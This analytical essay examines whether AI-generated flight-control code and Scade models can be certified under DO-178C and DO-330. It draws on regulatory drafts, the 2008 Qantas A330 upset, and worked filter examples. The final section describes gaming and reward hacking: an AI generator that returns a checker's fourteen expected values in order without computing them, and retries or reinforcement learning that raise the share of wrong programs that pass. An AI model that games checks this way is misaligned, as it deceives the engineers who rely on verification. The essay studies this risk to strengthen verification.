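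Repeatable output is mostly an engineering problem. Many systems pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same request can produce different code. Deterministic decoding avoids this by always picking the most probable token. Rounding can still cause differences, because computers add long lists of numbers in parallel and the order may vary. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, since rounding loses the 1, but it gives 1 if the subtraction comes first. When two tokens are nearly tied, such a difference can change the choice and everything after it. A team can prevent these differences by running fixed weights on its own hardware with a fixed order of operations.

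Even then, correct code for one request is weak evidence about the next. KCG's tests carry over to new input models because KCG builds its code from a fixed set of patterns, but a language model may write quite different code when a request is reworded. Tests of a language model therefore support only a statistical claim. If 3,000 representative requests produce no wrong code, the error rate is below about one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. At a rate of one in 1,000, a program of 3,600 sheets, the size of Airbus's test program, would contain three or four wrong sheets on average.

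A team that holds the model's weights can easily freeze the version, because the weights are a file. The team must also freeze the prompt, the decoding program and the hardware. If it rents the model over the internet, the supplier can change or withdraw it, so the contract would have to guarantee a fixed copy. Freezing also means that the qualified model becomes outdated as better ones come out, which already happens with conventional generators.

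The requirement for a traceable design is much harder to meet. At TQL-1, the developers must trace requirements through the design to the source code. They could do this for the program that runs the language model, but not for the weights. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the average error over many examples, so no particular weight follows from a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard for learned components, describes the machine's low-level design as "not directly traceable to functional needs", which is also true of a generator built by training.

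If KCG mistranslates a block, its developers can correct the faulty rule and repeat the affected tests. Retraining a language model to correct the same mistake may change its output for any other input, so its developers would have to repeat all the tests. Fixed weights and deterministic decoding make each version's output repeatable, but they don't limit what retraining changes.

Coverage of the tool's internals is also an obstacle that stands. At TQL-1 the tests must achieve MC/DC on the generator's source code, and for a neural network this says almost nothing. Take a network with three units that computes the filter's limiter. Its weights w are 1, −1 and 1, and its offsets b are −15, −15 and −30:

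```c
for (i = 0; i < 3; i++) {
  s = w[i] * u + b[i];
  h[i] = (s > 0.0f) ? s : 0.0f;
}
out = u - h[0] + h[1] + 0.5f * h[2];
```

For an input of 20, the three values of h are 5, 0 and 0, and the output is 15 degrees, which is correct. This single test gives complete coverage, because `s > 0` is true for the first unit and false for the others. But for an input of 40, the values of h are 25, 0 and 10, and the output is 20 degrees. In handwritten code, the third unit would probably be a branch that starts with `if (u > 30)`, and the coverage report would show that no test had entered it.

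A team could expose the problem here by measuring coverage of units instead of lines. But in a model with billions of weights, no requirement describes what a given unit is for, so the team couldn't tell whether an inactive unit meant a missing test or an unwanted function.

Traceability and coverage both concern the tool's internals, so neither is an obstacle at TQL-5, the level that would apply to a language model that only replaced part of the source-code review. The team would still have to specify which errors the model must detect and show that it detects them, so Charrier's question about error rates remains. As written, though, DO-330 requires far less of an AI reviewer than of an AI generator whose output nobody checks.

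### What regulators have published

Authorities could accept other evidence in place of a traceable design, but most of their published work on AI concerns learned components that run on the aircraft, such as a network that recognises a runway in a camera image. Few documents deal with AI tools that stay on the ground, such as code generators.

| Document | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983, from EUROCAE and SAE | Draft, due at the end of 2026 | Learned components in aircraft and air traffic systems |
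| NPA 2025-07, from EASA | Comments closed in March 2026 | AI systems that assist people or work with them |
| AI Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03, from EASA | Comments closed in August 2026 | The same, plus advanced automation |
| Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance, from the FAA | Published in July 2024 | General approach to the safety of AI in aviation |
| EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference | Discussion paper | AI in aviation generally, with a paragraph on tools |

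ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983, comes closest to offering an alternative kind of evidence. It requires what it calls learning assurance, which covers performance and data quality, and its test for a component is whether errors stay within accepted thresholds. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue covers only components trained offline on labelled examples, and only up to Level C. The committee describes this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The first issue therefore excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts. Makers of language models often also use this method.

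The draft has also taken longer than planned. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped at that time to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's page, now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with a report on reinforcement learning due in mid-2027. Even if an authority applied the draft's approach to tools by analogy, the approach would only extend to Level C, so it would not support a Level A generator.

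NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first proposed regulation on AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers systems that learn from data and either assist people or cooperate with them. EASA hopes to extend it to more areas of aviation later. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the first proposal and planned a second proposal for individual areas of aviation.

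*How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone-regulation website 120magl, reports that EASA's proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and AI verification tools that work without independent human checks. If this secondhand summary is accurate, the proposal is stricter about an AI reviewer than DO-330's TQL-5 would be. The exclusion isn't a ban, but it would leave an applicant with no agreed specifications to follow.

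Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper widens the technical scope to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations that may have no human present. EASA calls it the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list "Trustworthy AI tools" as a separate line of work alongside the rulemaking and the concept paper.

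EASA's clearest statement on tools is a paper for the directors general of civil aviation in Asia and the Pacific, who met in Kuala Lumpur in September 2026 (EASA, 2026). It proposes a risk-based filter for AI tools that approved organisations use. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, the tool should have a qualification level that matches the risk.

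For code generators, this is the same rule as section 12.2 of DO-178C, with "AI" added. The paper gives no method for qualifying a language model whose output nobody verifies. It is a discussion paper, so it doesn't bind applicants.

In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that AI poses new risks "if not appropriately qualified and used" and explains how the agency intends to develop assurance methods. The FAA doesn't appear to have published a separate position on AI development tools, so its circular on DO-178C and DO-330 remains the guide. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) compares the American and European frameworks for learned components on board aircraft and finds them complementary but different, so a manufacturer that sells in both markets may have to satisfy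 both.

The most specific work on qualifying AI tools is taking place outside aviation. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, a slide deck from a workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems, cites a draft international standard, ISO 22440, that has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. An aviation authority would still have to accept that standard before applicants could earn certification credit by following it.

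### AI ahead of a qualified generator

The second proposal, placing the AI generator ahead of a qualified one, avoids having to qualify a language model. Engineers write the high-level requirements, and the AI generator drafts a Scade model from them. Scade's semantic checks reject drafts without a definite meaning, and engineers review and simulate the rest. KCG, Scade's qualified generator, then generates the C code. KCG's certification credit doesn't depend on who drew the model, as long as people have verified the model as DO-331 requires. With Simulink, the team could use a generator qualified for the level the project needs, or Embedded Coder with the Code Inspector.

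In this arrangement, KCG generates the code, and its output follows a coding standard by design. DO-178C requires projects to define and follow such standards, so *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), a study of C++, stresses that engineers must analyse LLM-written code for compliance. Some of the AI's choices are also easier to see in a diagram than in C. In the filter's model, the wire from the limiter goes either to the output alone or to both the output and the delay, so a reviewer can see how the AI read the 15-degree requirement. In a long C function, the same choice may depend on which variable one line assigns.

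People still have considerable work to do. DO-331 has 13 objectives for a design model, and three more if the team claims credit for simulation.

| What people must verify | For the filter |
|---|---|
| The model complies with the high-level requirements | Does it follow the command smoothly and stop at 15 degrees? |
| It is accurate and consistent | Are the gain and limit right, and do units and signs agree everywhere? |
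| It suits the target computer | Can the computer run it in every cycle with the available arithmetic? |
| It is verifiable | Can a test show whether each part works? |
| It conforms to the modelling standards | Does it use only permitted blocks and layouts? |
| It traces to the high-level requirements | Does every block serve a requirement? |
| Its algorithms are accurate | Does rounding stay harmless over a long flight? |
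| The architecture meets five similar objectives | Does the filter run after the sensor reading it needs? |
| Partitions keep their separation | Could less critical software overwrite the remembered y? |
| Simulation cases, procedures and results are correct (three objectives) | Do the expected values 2, 3.8 and 5.42 come from the requirements? |

The semantic checks help with consistency, and tools can find forbidden blocks, but people still have to answer most of these questions. If AI also drafts the high-level requirements, people must verify those against the system requirements, which adds seven objectives.

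Level A requires independence for several of these objectives. An engineer who wrote the prompt and edited the draft helped produce the model, so someone else should verify it. A team that replaces one of its two engineers with a language model would lack an independent reviewer.

### Drafting experiments and products

Engineers have started trying this on avionics work. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (Lalchandani, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework built with Boeing AI and aligned with DO-331. Fine-tuned language models draft the textual high-level requirements and the model-based low-level requirements. The framework then derives test cases, including abnormal ones, and evaluates them by inserting single faults into sample models and counting how many the tests detect.

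In the filter, such a fault might change the gain from 0.1 to 0.2. The first output after a step to 20 degrees would then be 4 instead of 2, and a test would fail. But if the language model had written 12 degrees instead of 15 in the requirements, the tests derived from them would also use 12. Inserting faults measures how well the tests protect the model from later changes. People have to verify separately that the requirements match what the system engineers wanted.

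Other researchers focus on getting AI to build working Simulink models at all. *SimuAgent* (2026) and *SimuGen* (2025) both report that public Simulink models are scarce, so language models have had far less to learn from than they have for ordinary code. SimuAgent uses reinforcement learning to improve its language model with feedback from its tools and environment. SimuGen turns a picture of a block diagram into a working Simulink model. One of its agents reviews the components against Simulink's modelling standards, a check that corresponds to one row of the table above.

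*SimuVerity* (2026) is a benchmark of 101 such tasks in ten engineering fields, ten of them in aerospace. In each task, the AI gets a written specification of the system, its interfaces, operating conditions, mechanisms and dynamics, and must build a complete model that runs. It can choose any blocks, layout and hierarchy. This is fair for a benchmark, because many different models can be right, but a model is easier to review when the AI has less freedom. Airbus builds its sheets from 145 familiar symbols, so engineers there don't have to work out a new structure on every page. An aircraft manufacturer would probably want to restrict AI drafts in the same way.

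Research on formal models suggests that the simplest errors are disappearing quickly. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) reviews seven articles on generating models for model checkers. In one set of experiments, GPT-4 never produced a model that compiled on the first attempt, and the researchers had to correct its models by hand. In another, GPT-5 did well at writing syntactically valid models from plans in plain language. KCG would already catch syntax errors before generating any code, so this progress saves time, but reviewers still have to check whether a model means what it should.

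*UPPAAi* (2026) combines a language model with UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with timing requirements. The language model writes the system model and can also write the properties it must satisfy. UPPAAL exhaustively checks the model against those properties, and the user stays in control of both. UPPAAL could, for example, check whether a flight-control computer always disconnects within a set time after its two channels start to disagree. The paper acknowledges that UPPAAL examines a model "whose fidelity is itself in question". If the language model has left out a sensor delay, the proof will apply to an aircraft that responds faster than the real one.

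Commercial products have begun more modestly. Ansys added its AI assistant, Engineering Copilot, to Scade One, its newest modelling tool, in the 2025 R2 release and kept it in 2026 R1. The company says the assistant guides users through modelling tasks. The engineer still draws the model, and the company's description includes no measurements of time saved or errors avoided.

### When review becomes the bottleneck

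The main objection to AI drafting is that people were already spending most of their time on verification. If verification takes 80 percent of the budget, the top of Ansys' estimate, a project would save at most 20 percent even if AI did all the other work for free. Camus and Dion estimate savings in the same range for an unqualified code generator. A drafting tool that leaves all of the review in place should save about as much, however fast it becomes.

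Review could also take longer than before. Suppose that drawing a sheet takes six hours and reviewing it takes two. With an AI draft, the engineer might spend one hour on prompts and corrections, and the reviewer might need three hours because no author can explain why a block is there. The total falls from eight hours to four. For 3,600 sheets, review alone would take 10,800 hours, or nearly seven years of one person's work at 1,600 hours a year. (All the hours per sheet are invented.)

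Review time depends heavily on how the AI handles changes. If a new version alters 5 percent of the 3,600 sheets, people have to review 180 of them, which takes 540 hours. If the AI redraws the whole model each time, they have to review every sheet again. A team can avoid most of this repeat review by letting the AI edit only the affected sheets and automatically comparing the new model with the old one.

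Careless review is more dangerous than slow review, because it can let an error reach the aircraft. Thomas and Wagner (2026) warn in *Culture Clashes* that engineers of safety-critical systems may rely too much on language models or reject them without good reason. They classify uses by how autonomously the model works, how much its output matters and how observable that output is. A Scade sheet is quite observable, because reviewers can read it and simulate it. The classification therefore favours this proposal over having an AI write thousands of lines of C directly.

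Still, a neat diagram can look more trustworthy than it is, so reviewers may miss more errors in an AI's draft than in an engineer's. Suppose each draft contains 20 errors. If reviewers find 90 percent of the engineer's errors and 70 percent of the AI's, two remain in the engineer's draft and six in the AI's. The AI would have to make fewer than seven errors to leave as few as the engineer did. A company can measure these rates by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many its reviewers find, much as Lalchandani and colleagues insert faults to judge their tests. EASA makes a related point about AI in operation, saying that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

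Automating part of the review would relieve the reviewers, but the tool that does it may itself need qualification. At Level A, an AI reviewer would need TQL-5 if it replaced only part of the model review, and TQL-4 if the team also dropped other checks because of its result. TQL-4 requires a complete set of tool requirements, which nobody yet knows how to write for a language model. An AI assistant that points out suspicious blocks to a person who still reviews the whole sheet needs no qualification, but it saves less time.

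## The objection that AI writes the design as well as the code

When engineers review a Scade model that an AI system drafted, they are judging a design, and the record of qualified generators and verified compilers doesn't help them do that. KCG and CompCert start from a finished model or C program that people have written, reviewed, simulated and in many cases flown, and both tools count as correct if their output matches that source.

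An AI generator that starts from the sentence about 15 degrees has no such source. It chooses a design and writes it as code, so the team can compare the code only with that sentence. The precedent may therefore not transfer at all, because decades of evidence that generators copy faithfully have no bearing on whether an AI system designs well.

### Two programs for one requirement

Here are two versions of the filter, where lim(x) limits x to the range from −15 to 15:

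```
A:  y = y + 0.1*(u - y)          out = lim(y)
B:  y = lim(y + 0.1*(u - y))     out = y
```

The pilot holds a 20-degree command for a long time and then releases the stick. By then the stored value has climbed to almost 20 in A but stopped at 15 in B.

| Cycles after release | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 12.15 |
| 3 | 14.58 | 10.94 |
| 4 | 13.12 | 9.84 |
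| 11 | 6.28 | 4.71 |
| 14 | 4.58 | 3.43 |

Both programs stay within 15 degrees, so a checker given only the bound accepts both. The difference grows with the command. After a long 40-degree command, A stays at the limit for nine cycles, while B again drops to 13.5 degrees immediately.

That favors B, but B handles a rapidly alternating command worse than A does. Suppose the command alternates between 26 and 8 degrees from one cycle to the next, averaging 17. A's stored value stays above 16.5, so its output is a steady 15. B's output moves between 15 and 14.3 every cycle, which would wear the actuator. Which program is right depends on the aircraft, and the requirement doesn't settle it.

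In a Scade model, the wiring of a limiter records a design choice, and a checker can compare the code with it. An AI system that writes the C directly leaves no separate record of that choice.

The requirement also leaves other choices open, such as the filter's starting value. Suppose a second computer takes over while the surface is at 8 degrees and the command is also 8. If the filter starts from zero, its first output is 0.8, and the surface jumps by more than seven degrees although the pilot hasn't moved the controls. A filter that starts from the current surface position avoids this. With ten independent choices like this, each with two options, 1,024 different programs would satisfy the same requirement.

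Human engineers also fill gaps in requirements, and their work is still considered checkable. They can ask the system team what it wants, but so can a well-built AI assistant. How well the existing process catches bad choices matters more than who makes them, and the aviation record provides some evidence of how well it does so.

### The Qantas accident

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when it suddenly pitched down. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years. Its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the pitch-down to a flaw in an algorithm that had been in service since the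 early 1990s.

The algorithm processed the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls if this angle gets too high, so the flight-control computers push the nose down when they detect a high angle. Three separate units supply the reading. For most measurements the computers use the middle of the three values, which makes a single faulty unit harmless.

Angle of attack was an exception because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong in the same way and outvote the good sensor on the left. The designers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and added rules for suspicious readings:

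1. If reading 1 or 2 strays too far from the middle value, keep using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. When the 1.2 seconds are over, accept the average of the current readings once, without comparing them and without limiting how far the value may jump.
3. Then go back to normal, where the value can change only gradually.

A separate rule permanently rejected any unit that deviated for more than a second. Together, the rules handled a sudden jump, a steady drift, a single spike and most series of spikes, but not a second spike that was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ran out.

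On the Qantas flight, unit 1 sent many short spikes and marked them as valid. In Airbus's reconstruction of the first pitch-down, sensor 1 read 50.6 degrees at the critical moment and sensor 2 read 2.3, so the computers used about 26 degrees. Two protections responded, one with 4 degrees of elevator and the other with 6. For about 1.8 seconds the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the pitch. (If the average had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have switched off one of the two protections, so a wilder reading would have done less harm.)

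The redundant computers gave little protection. The two channels of the first computer disagreed only because they had sampled the readings at slightly different times, and the computer lost control of the elevators because of this disagreement only after the aircraft had pitched down. Other primary computers took over with the same algorithm, and less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, the second primary computer commanded another pitch-down.

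The code did what the design prescribed. Airbus had written the functional requirements in its formal SAO notation and had generated much of the software from them automatically. It makes no difference whether a person or a generator coded this routine, because a qualified generator would have reproduced the 1.2-second rule exactly, and CompCert, under its correctness theorem, would have preserved the rule in the object code.

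### How the flaw got in

The A330 and A340 project began with the A320's algorithm, which had no 1.2-second rule. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was right. Airbus redesigned the algorithm to deal with this, and the redesign introduced the flaw. Safety assessment, simulation and tests of the new version did not expose it.

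The safety assessment had listed the right danger, a pitch-down command that the crew can't counteract. The only cause it identified was two units giving wrong data at the same time, which it estimated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The units' manufacturer had not identified repeated spikes as a possible failure mode. Airbus told the ATSB that it had assumed the algorithm was robust to any problem in a single unit.

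One pitch-down in 28 million flight hours is about 3.6 per 100 million. Regulations allow up to 10 per 100 million for a failure of this severity, which they class as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic". The algorithm therefore met its numerical target, but Airbus still redesigned it. According to ATSB (2011), incorrect data from any one of the three units does not affect the new version.

The accident supports the objection in one respect, because accurate translation gave no protection against a wrong design. But people wrote this design in a formal notation, other people reviewed it, and it was run in simulators and on test aircraft. The good record of code generators is therefore no evidence about the design step, which is hard even for a very experienced company. The accident does not establish that an AI system would have done worse.

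### The A320 software update of 2025

A more recent case may belong here too. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark descended without a command. The autopilot corrected the descent after several seconds, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*, which cites French investigators. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation may corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. EASA issued an emergency directive the same day.

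FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. AirInsight quotes wording that links the problem to one version of the elevator and aileron computer running one version of its software, L104. In the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure.

EASA attributes the problem to "a susceptibility introduced by a software update". This description doesn't identify the kind of mistake, which could have been a gap in the requirements, a coding fault or a side effect of how the compiler laid out the data. EASA has since replaced the emergency directive with a permanent one that gives operators other ways to comply.

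In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a thread on a mailing list for system-safety specialists, one contributor speculates that, in theory, a condition in the new software might depend on stored data in a way the old software did not, so a flipped bit could change which branch the program takes. He also links to a FlightGlobal article whose headline says the update was designed to protect against loss of control in flight. If that is accurate, the case resembles the Qantas one, because a change meant to make the aircraft safer would have introduced a new weakness.

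The filter shows how a design choice can determine the effect of a flipped bit. Suppose the command is zero and the stored value is 3.8 when radiation flips one bit of its exponent, turning it into about 7 × 10^19. In B, the limiter cuts the stored value to 15 in the next cycle, and the output falls below 5 degrees within 12 cycles, or about half a second at 25 cycles a second. In A, only the output is limited, so the stored value shrinks by a tenth per cycle and the surface stays at full deflection for about 400 cycles, or roughly 16 seconds.

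Both programs still meet the 15-degree requirement throughout. Real flight computers have defences that this small example lacks, including memory that detects and corrects flipped bits, and a second channel whose output would probably differ. But a compiler proof such as CompCert's assumes that memory returns what the program stored. A team that wants the controller to survive corrupted memory has to include that in the requirements.

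Until investigators publish a detailed explanation of the cause, the A320 case is weak evidence for the objection. It does show that a small software change can matter on thousands of aircraft at once.

### Where serious faults come from

The Qantas fault appears to be typical, which strengthens the objection. The ATSB reports wide agreement that when software contributes to accidents and serious incidents, the flaw usually lies in the requirements rather than the code. In aerospace, the requirements are typically incomplete, leaving out an interaction with another system or a state that the software can't handle. The bureau cites Lutz (1993) and Leveson (2004) for this but gives no percentages. It also notes that nobody has systematically evaluated how much software design problems contribute to flight-control incidents, and that it found no sign that these systems fall short of appropriate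 safety levels.

The pattern is easy to misread because faults found in service are only those that survived verification. As an invented example, suppose a project makes 100 coding mistakes and 20 requirements mistakes. Checking the code against the requirements removes 99 percent of the coding mistakes, and reviews and flight tests remove half of the requirements mistakes. One coding mistake and ten requirements mistakes then reach service, although the project made five times as many coding mistakes as requirements mistakes.

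In this example, a perfect code generator would reduce the faults in service from eleven to ten. That is a small gain if the only aim is fewer accidents, although the generator would also save the work of catching the other 99 coding mistakes. If an AI system doubled the number of requirements and design mistakes to 40, twenty would reach service even with perfect translation. If it halved the number to 10, five would. The outcome depends almost entirely on the quality of the AI's designs and on how many of its mistakes people catch, and the aviation precedent doesn't provide a figure for either.

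### What a proof about an aircraft leaves out

A wider criticism is that a formal proof about any physical system holds only for the description it starts from, as the actuator example showed for aircraft.

That description can fail in several places. The equations of motion are approximations. The proof may need facts about the current state of the world that no sensor supplies. The machine on the runway may differ from the one in the proof because of a manufacturing defect or a loose connector. And the harm to be prevented may be hard to define. Critics accept that proofs about the internal logic of software are worthwhile, but for physical systems they expect estimates of failure rates, not guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a similar argument in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks many papers substantially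 over-claim.

The critics' hardest examples come from biology, such as proving that a new DNA sequence can't hurt anyone. Flight control is much easier because engineers have good models of how an aircraft responds to its elevators and can test them in flight. Defenders of formal guarantees also reply that nobody needs to verify arbitrary machines, since engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify. Airbus did something like this when it restricted its sheets to a small library of symbols.

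The criticism is stronger where the controller connects to other equipment. To prove anything about the Qantas algorithm, somebody would have had to specify what data a faulty unit can send. Before 2008, a reasonable list would have included jumps, drifts and single spikes. The algorithm handled all of these, so the proof would have succeeded and the accident would still have happened. The ATSB made a related point in 2011 about automated safety analysis, which builds a model of a system and searches it for dangerous combinations of failures. The search can find only the kinds of faults the model covers, and most projects up to then had covered simple, permanent ones. The bureau doubted that such tools would have found two spikes a fixed time apart.

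### Asking for more than a bound

One reply to all this is to write better specifications. For the Qantas algorithm, a better one need not have been longer. Instead of listing known failures, it could have allowed unit 1 to send anything at all, which is the kind of cautious world model that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends. The requirement might read: "If units 2 and 3 are correct, the value used stays within 3 degrees of the true angle, whatever unit 1 sends." (The 3 degrees are invented.)

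A model checker could test this requirement against every sequence of readings. The computers compared the units 25 times a second, so 1.2 seconds is 30 readings. The checker would find that the rule fails when one spike comes at reading 0 and another at reading 30. A tester who tried random pairs of short spikes, with gaps of up to ten seconds, would hit the dangerous gap about once in 250 attempts. The algorithm is small enough that an exhaustive search looks feasible.

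Airbus had assumed almost exactly what this requirement states. The ATSB doubted that writing the assumption down would have helped, because Airbus had already considered other kinds of wrong data and might not have done any further analysis. That seems right for a process of reviews and selected tests, but it is less convincing for a team that must pass every written requirement to an exhaustive checker, because the checker would have tried the case that nobody imagined. The ATSB thought that engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically examining all types of input in every mode of the algorithm, especially in the transitions between modes.

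But a better specification can't remove the need to choose. Suppose the team also requires the value to stay within 3 degrees of the truth when sensors 2 and 3 are both wrong in the same way, as in the 1991 test flight. If sensor 1 reads 2 degrees and the other two read 12, either the true angle is 2 and sensors 2 and 3 are wrong, or it is 12 and sensor 1 is wrong. The readings are the same in both cases, and no number is within 3 degrees of both 2 and 12, so no algorithm that uses only these readings can meet both requirements.

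The team has to give up one requirement, limit how long it applies, or bring in other information. For example, the program could compare the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch, one of several features that the ATSB lists as helpful in hindsight. A checker can show that the requirements conflict, but someone who knows the sensors and the aircraft has to decide which one matters more and how to resolve the conflict.

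### Simulation, flight tests and review

Simulation and flight tests can catch mistakes that no requirement mentions, because a pilot or engineer may notice that the aircraft behaves badly. They apply equally to designs by people and by AI systems. Airbus tested the A330 and A340 flight controls in two engineering simulators before the flight software existed, then on test benches, on a ground rig with the real systems installed, and on aircraft that recorded more than 10,000 flight-control parameters. The 1991 flight exposed a problem that the earlier checks had missed.

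The same history shows the limit of this reply. The flight test led to a redesign, and the evidence collected for the old algorithm no longer covered the new one. Airbus repeated earlier tests and added one for the situation that had caused the problem, but it had no reason to test two spikes 1.2 seconds apart and didn't. EASA told the ATSB that a certifying authority wouldn't usually look closely at a change like this during development, since manufacturers generally present only the final design.

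An AI generator can redesign a control law so quickly that a team might get a new version every day. Each version would need its own simulations and, for some changes, its own flight tests. The team could reduce this testing by freezing the design early, as companies already do, but it would lose some of the speed that made the AI attractive.

People can also review the specification itself. This works best for visible mistakes, such as a limit of 15 degrees where the system engineers asked for 12, but the ATSB cites research showing that people detect omissions less easily than other errors. It also cites a NASA report which found that different safety engineers often draw substantially different fault trees for the same system. (A fault tree works backwards from a dangerous event to the combinations of causes that could produce it.) Checklists help somewhat, but none of the ones the ATSB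 sampled included repeated data spikes. The ATSB also found little research on how engineers evaluate a design, and listed this as a separate safety issue.

AI systems might help expose omissions in the requirements. Instead of asking for one controller, a team could ask for ten that all satisfy the written requirements, then have a solver search for an input on which two of them differ. For A and B, it would soon find the release after a long 20-degree command. The engineers would then decide whether the surface should be at 15 degrees or 13.5 one cycle after the pilot lets go. Their decision would become a new requirement, and the search would continue among the controllers that satisfy it.

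Answering such a question is far easier than thinking of it. But the method finds a gap only when the candidates fill it in different ways. If all ten filters start from zero, comparing them won't reveal that starting from zero is a mistake. Programs from one language model may well make the same choices, so a team would do better with candidates from several models and a few written by people.

### Testing the specification itself

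AI systems can also draft the specification, but the team then has to check the draft. It may reject a correct controller or, more dangerously, accept a wrong one. In the extreme case, every program satisfies the specification, for instance because it applies only under a condition that can never be true.

A team can test for both by running the specification against a program it knows is right and several it knows are wrong. Suppose the engineers have chosen B because they want the surface to return promptly. B is then the right program, and the wrong ones are a program that always outputs zero, a filter with no limiter, and A.

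| Draft specification | Accepts B | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is above 15 and below −15, it must be zero | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| The output stays between −15 and 15 | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| The output stays between −12 and 12 | No | 2 of 3 |
| The output stays between −15 and 15, and falls whenever the command is at least 1 degree below it, unless it is already at −15 | Yes | 3 of 3 |

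Every program satisfies the first draft, because no number is both above 15 and below −15. A proof tool would pass it without warning unless the tool checks for impossible conditions. The third draft rejects more wrong programs than the second, but it also rejects the correct one and would still accept a controller that never moves the surface.

The last draft needs both the exception at −15 and the 1-degree margin to avoid rejecting B. B's output can't fall any further at −15, and rounding stops the filter just short of its target. An AI system or an engineer drafting such a property may get it wrong on the first attempt. The last draft gives the right result for all three programs, but it would also pass a filter that moves twice as fast as it should.

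Published measurements address this problem only indirectly. PLC engineers found defects in the benchmark used by Tu and colleagues, so even published specifications can be faulty, but those defects don't give an error rate for a language model. Zhou and colleagues measured such a rate, but only for memory clauses, whose content follows from the code, whereas the choice between A and B doesn't follow from anything written down. The gripper controller that passed its own AI-written properties is a single case, so it doesn't give a rate either.

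A team using an AI-written specification of a control task would need to know how often such specifications accept a controller that an engineer would reject. None of these results gives that rate. Researchers could measure it by applying the test in the table above to a few hundred realistic requirements, with wrong controllers chosen by control engineers.

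## Whether a checker can withstand a generator that searches for acceptance

Engineers test a specification by trying it on incorrect controllers that resemble the mistakes people make. An AI generator that runs until something passes may produce controllers with other kinds of mistakes, because it keeps whatever the checker accepts. Bugs in a conventional code generator are unrelated to the checker's gaps, so the checker usually catches them.

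Suppose a checker runs the filter for fourteen cycles with a 20-degree command and compares the outputs with the expected 2, 3.8, 5.42 and so on. A program with the wrong gain fails in the first cycle, but one that ignores the command and returns the fourteen expected numbers in order passes. No ordinary fault in KCG would produce such a program, but a language model that has seen the expected values could write it in one attempt. A checker that covers every input would reject it, so the risk with better checkers depends on how many gaps they have and how easily an AI system finds them.

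### How many accepted outputs are wrong

Let p be the share of the generator's outputs that are wrong, and m the share of those wrong outputs that the checker misses. If the checker accepts every correct output, the accepted outputs consist of the correct ones, 1 − p, and the missed ones, pm. The share of accepted outputs that is wrong is therefore:

pm / (1 − p + pm)

| Case | p | m | Wrong among accepted | Wrong sheets in 3,600 |
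|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional generator with a rare, unrelated bug | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 |
| AI generator that is often wrong, with mistakes unrelated to the checker's gaps | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1% | 36 |
| AI generator that has found the gaps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 1,200 |

The checker is equally good in the first two cases, but the share of accepted code that is wrong is about 1,000 times higher in the second because the generator produces far more errors. If the checker also rejected half of the correct outputs in the second case, that share would rise from 1 to 2 percent.

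The third case differs because m depends on the generator as well as the checker. Suppose a team's checker rejects all 300 faulty programs collected from an old generator. The team can then say with 95 percent confidence that m is below 1 percent, but only for faults like those, and an AI generator's faults may be quite different.

### Retries and training

If every attempt at a task has the same p and m, rerunning the generator until something passes doesn't change the formula. Retrying is dangerous on tasks the generator can't do. Suppose each attempt at such a task has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling the checker. After 100 attempts, the chance that a wrong program has passed is about 10 percent, and after 1,000 attempts it is 63 percent. With only one attempt, the team would nearly always learn that the generator had failed.

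Training can raise m itself. In reinforcement learning with the checker's acceptance as the reward, a wrong program that passes earns as much as a correct one. Take the same impossible task, and suppose each round of training doubles the weight of accepted outputs relative to rejected ones. After ten rounds, the 1 in 1,000 has become about half of all outputs. On a task where the model sometimes writes a correct program, training strengthens the correct programs too, and they may well win. (The doubling is an invented rate.)

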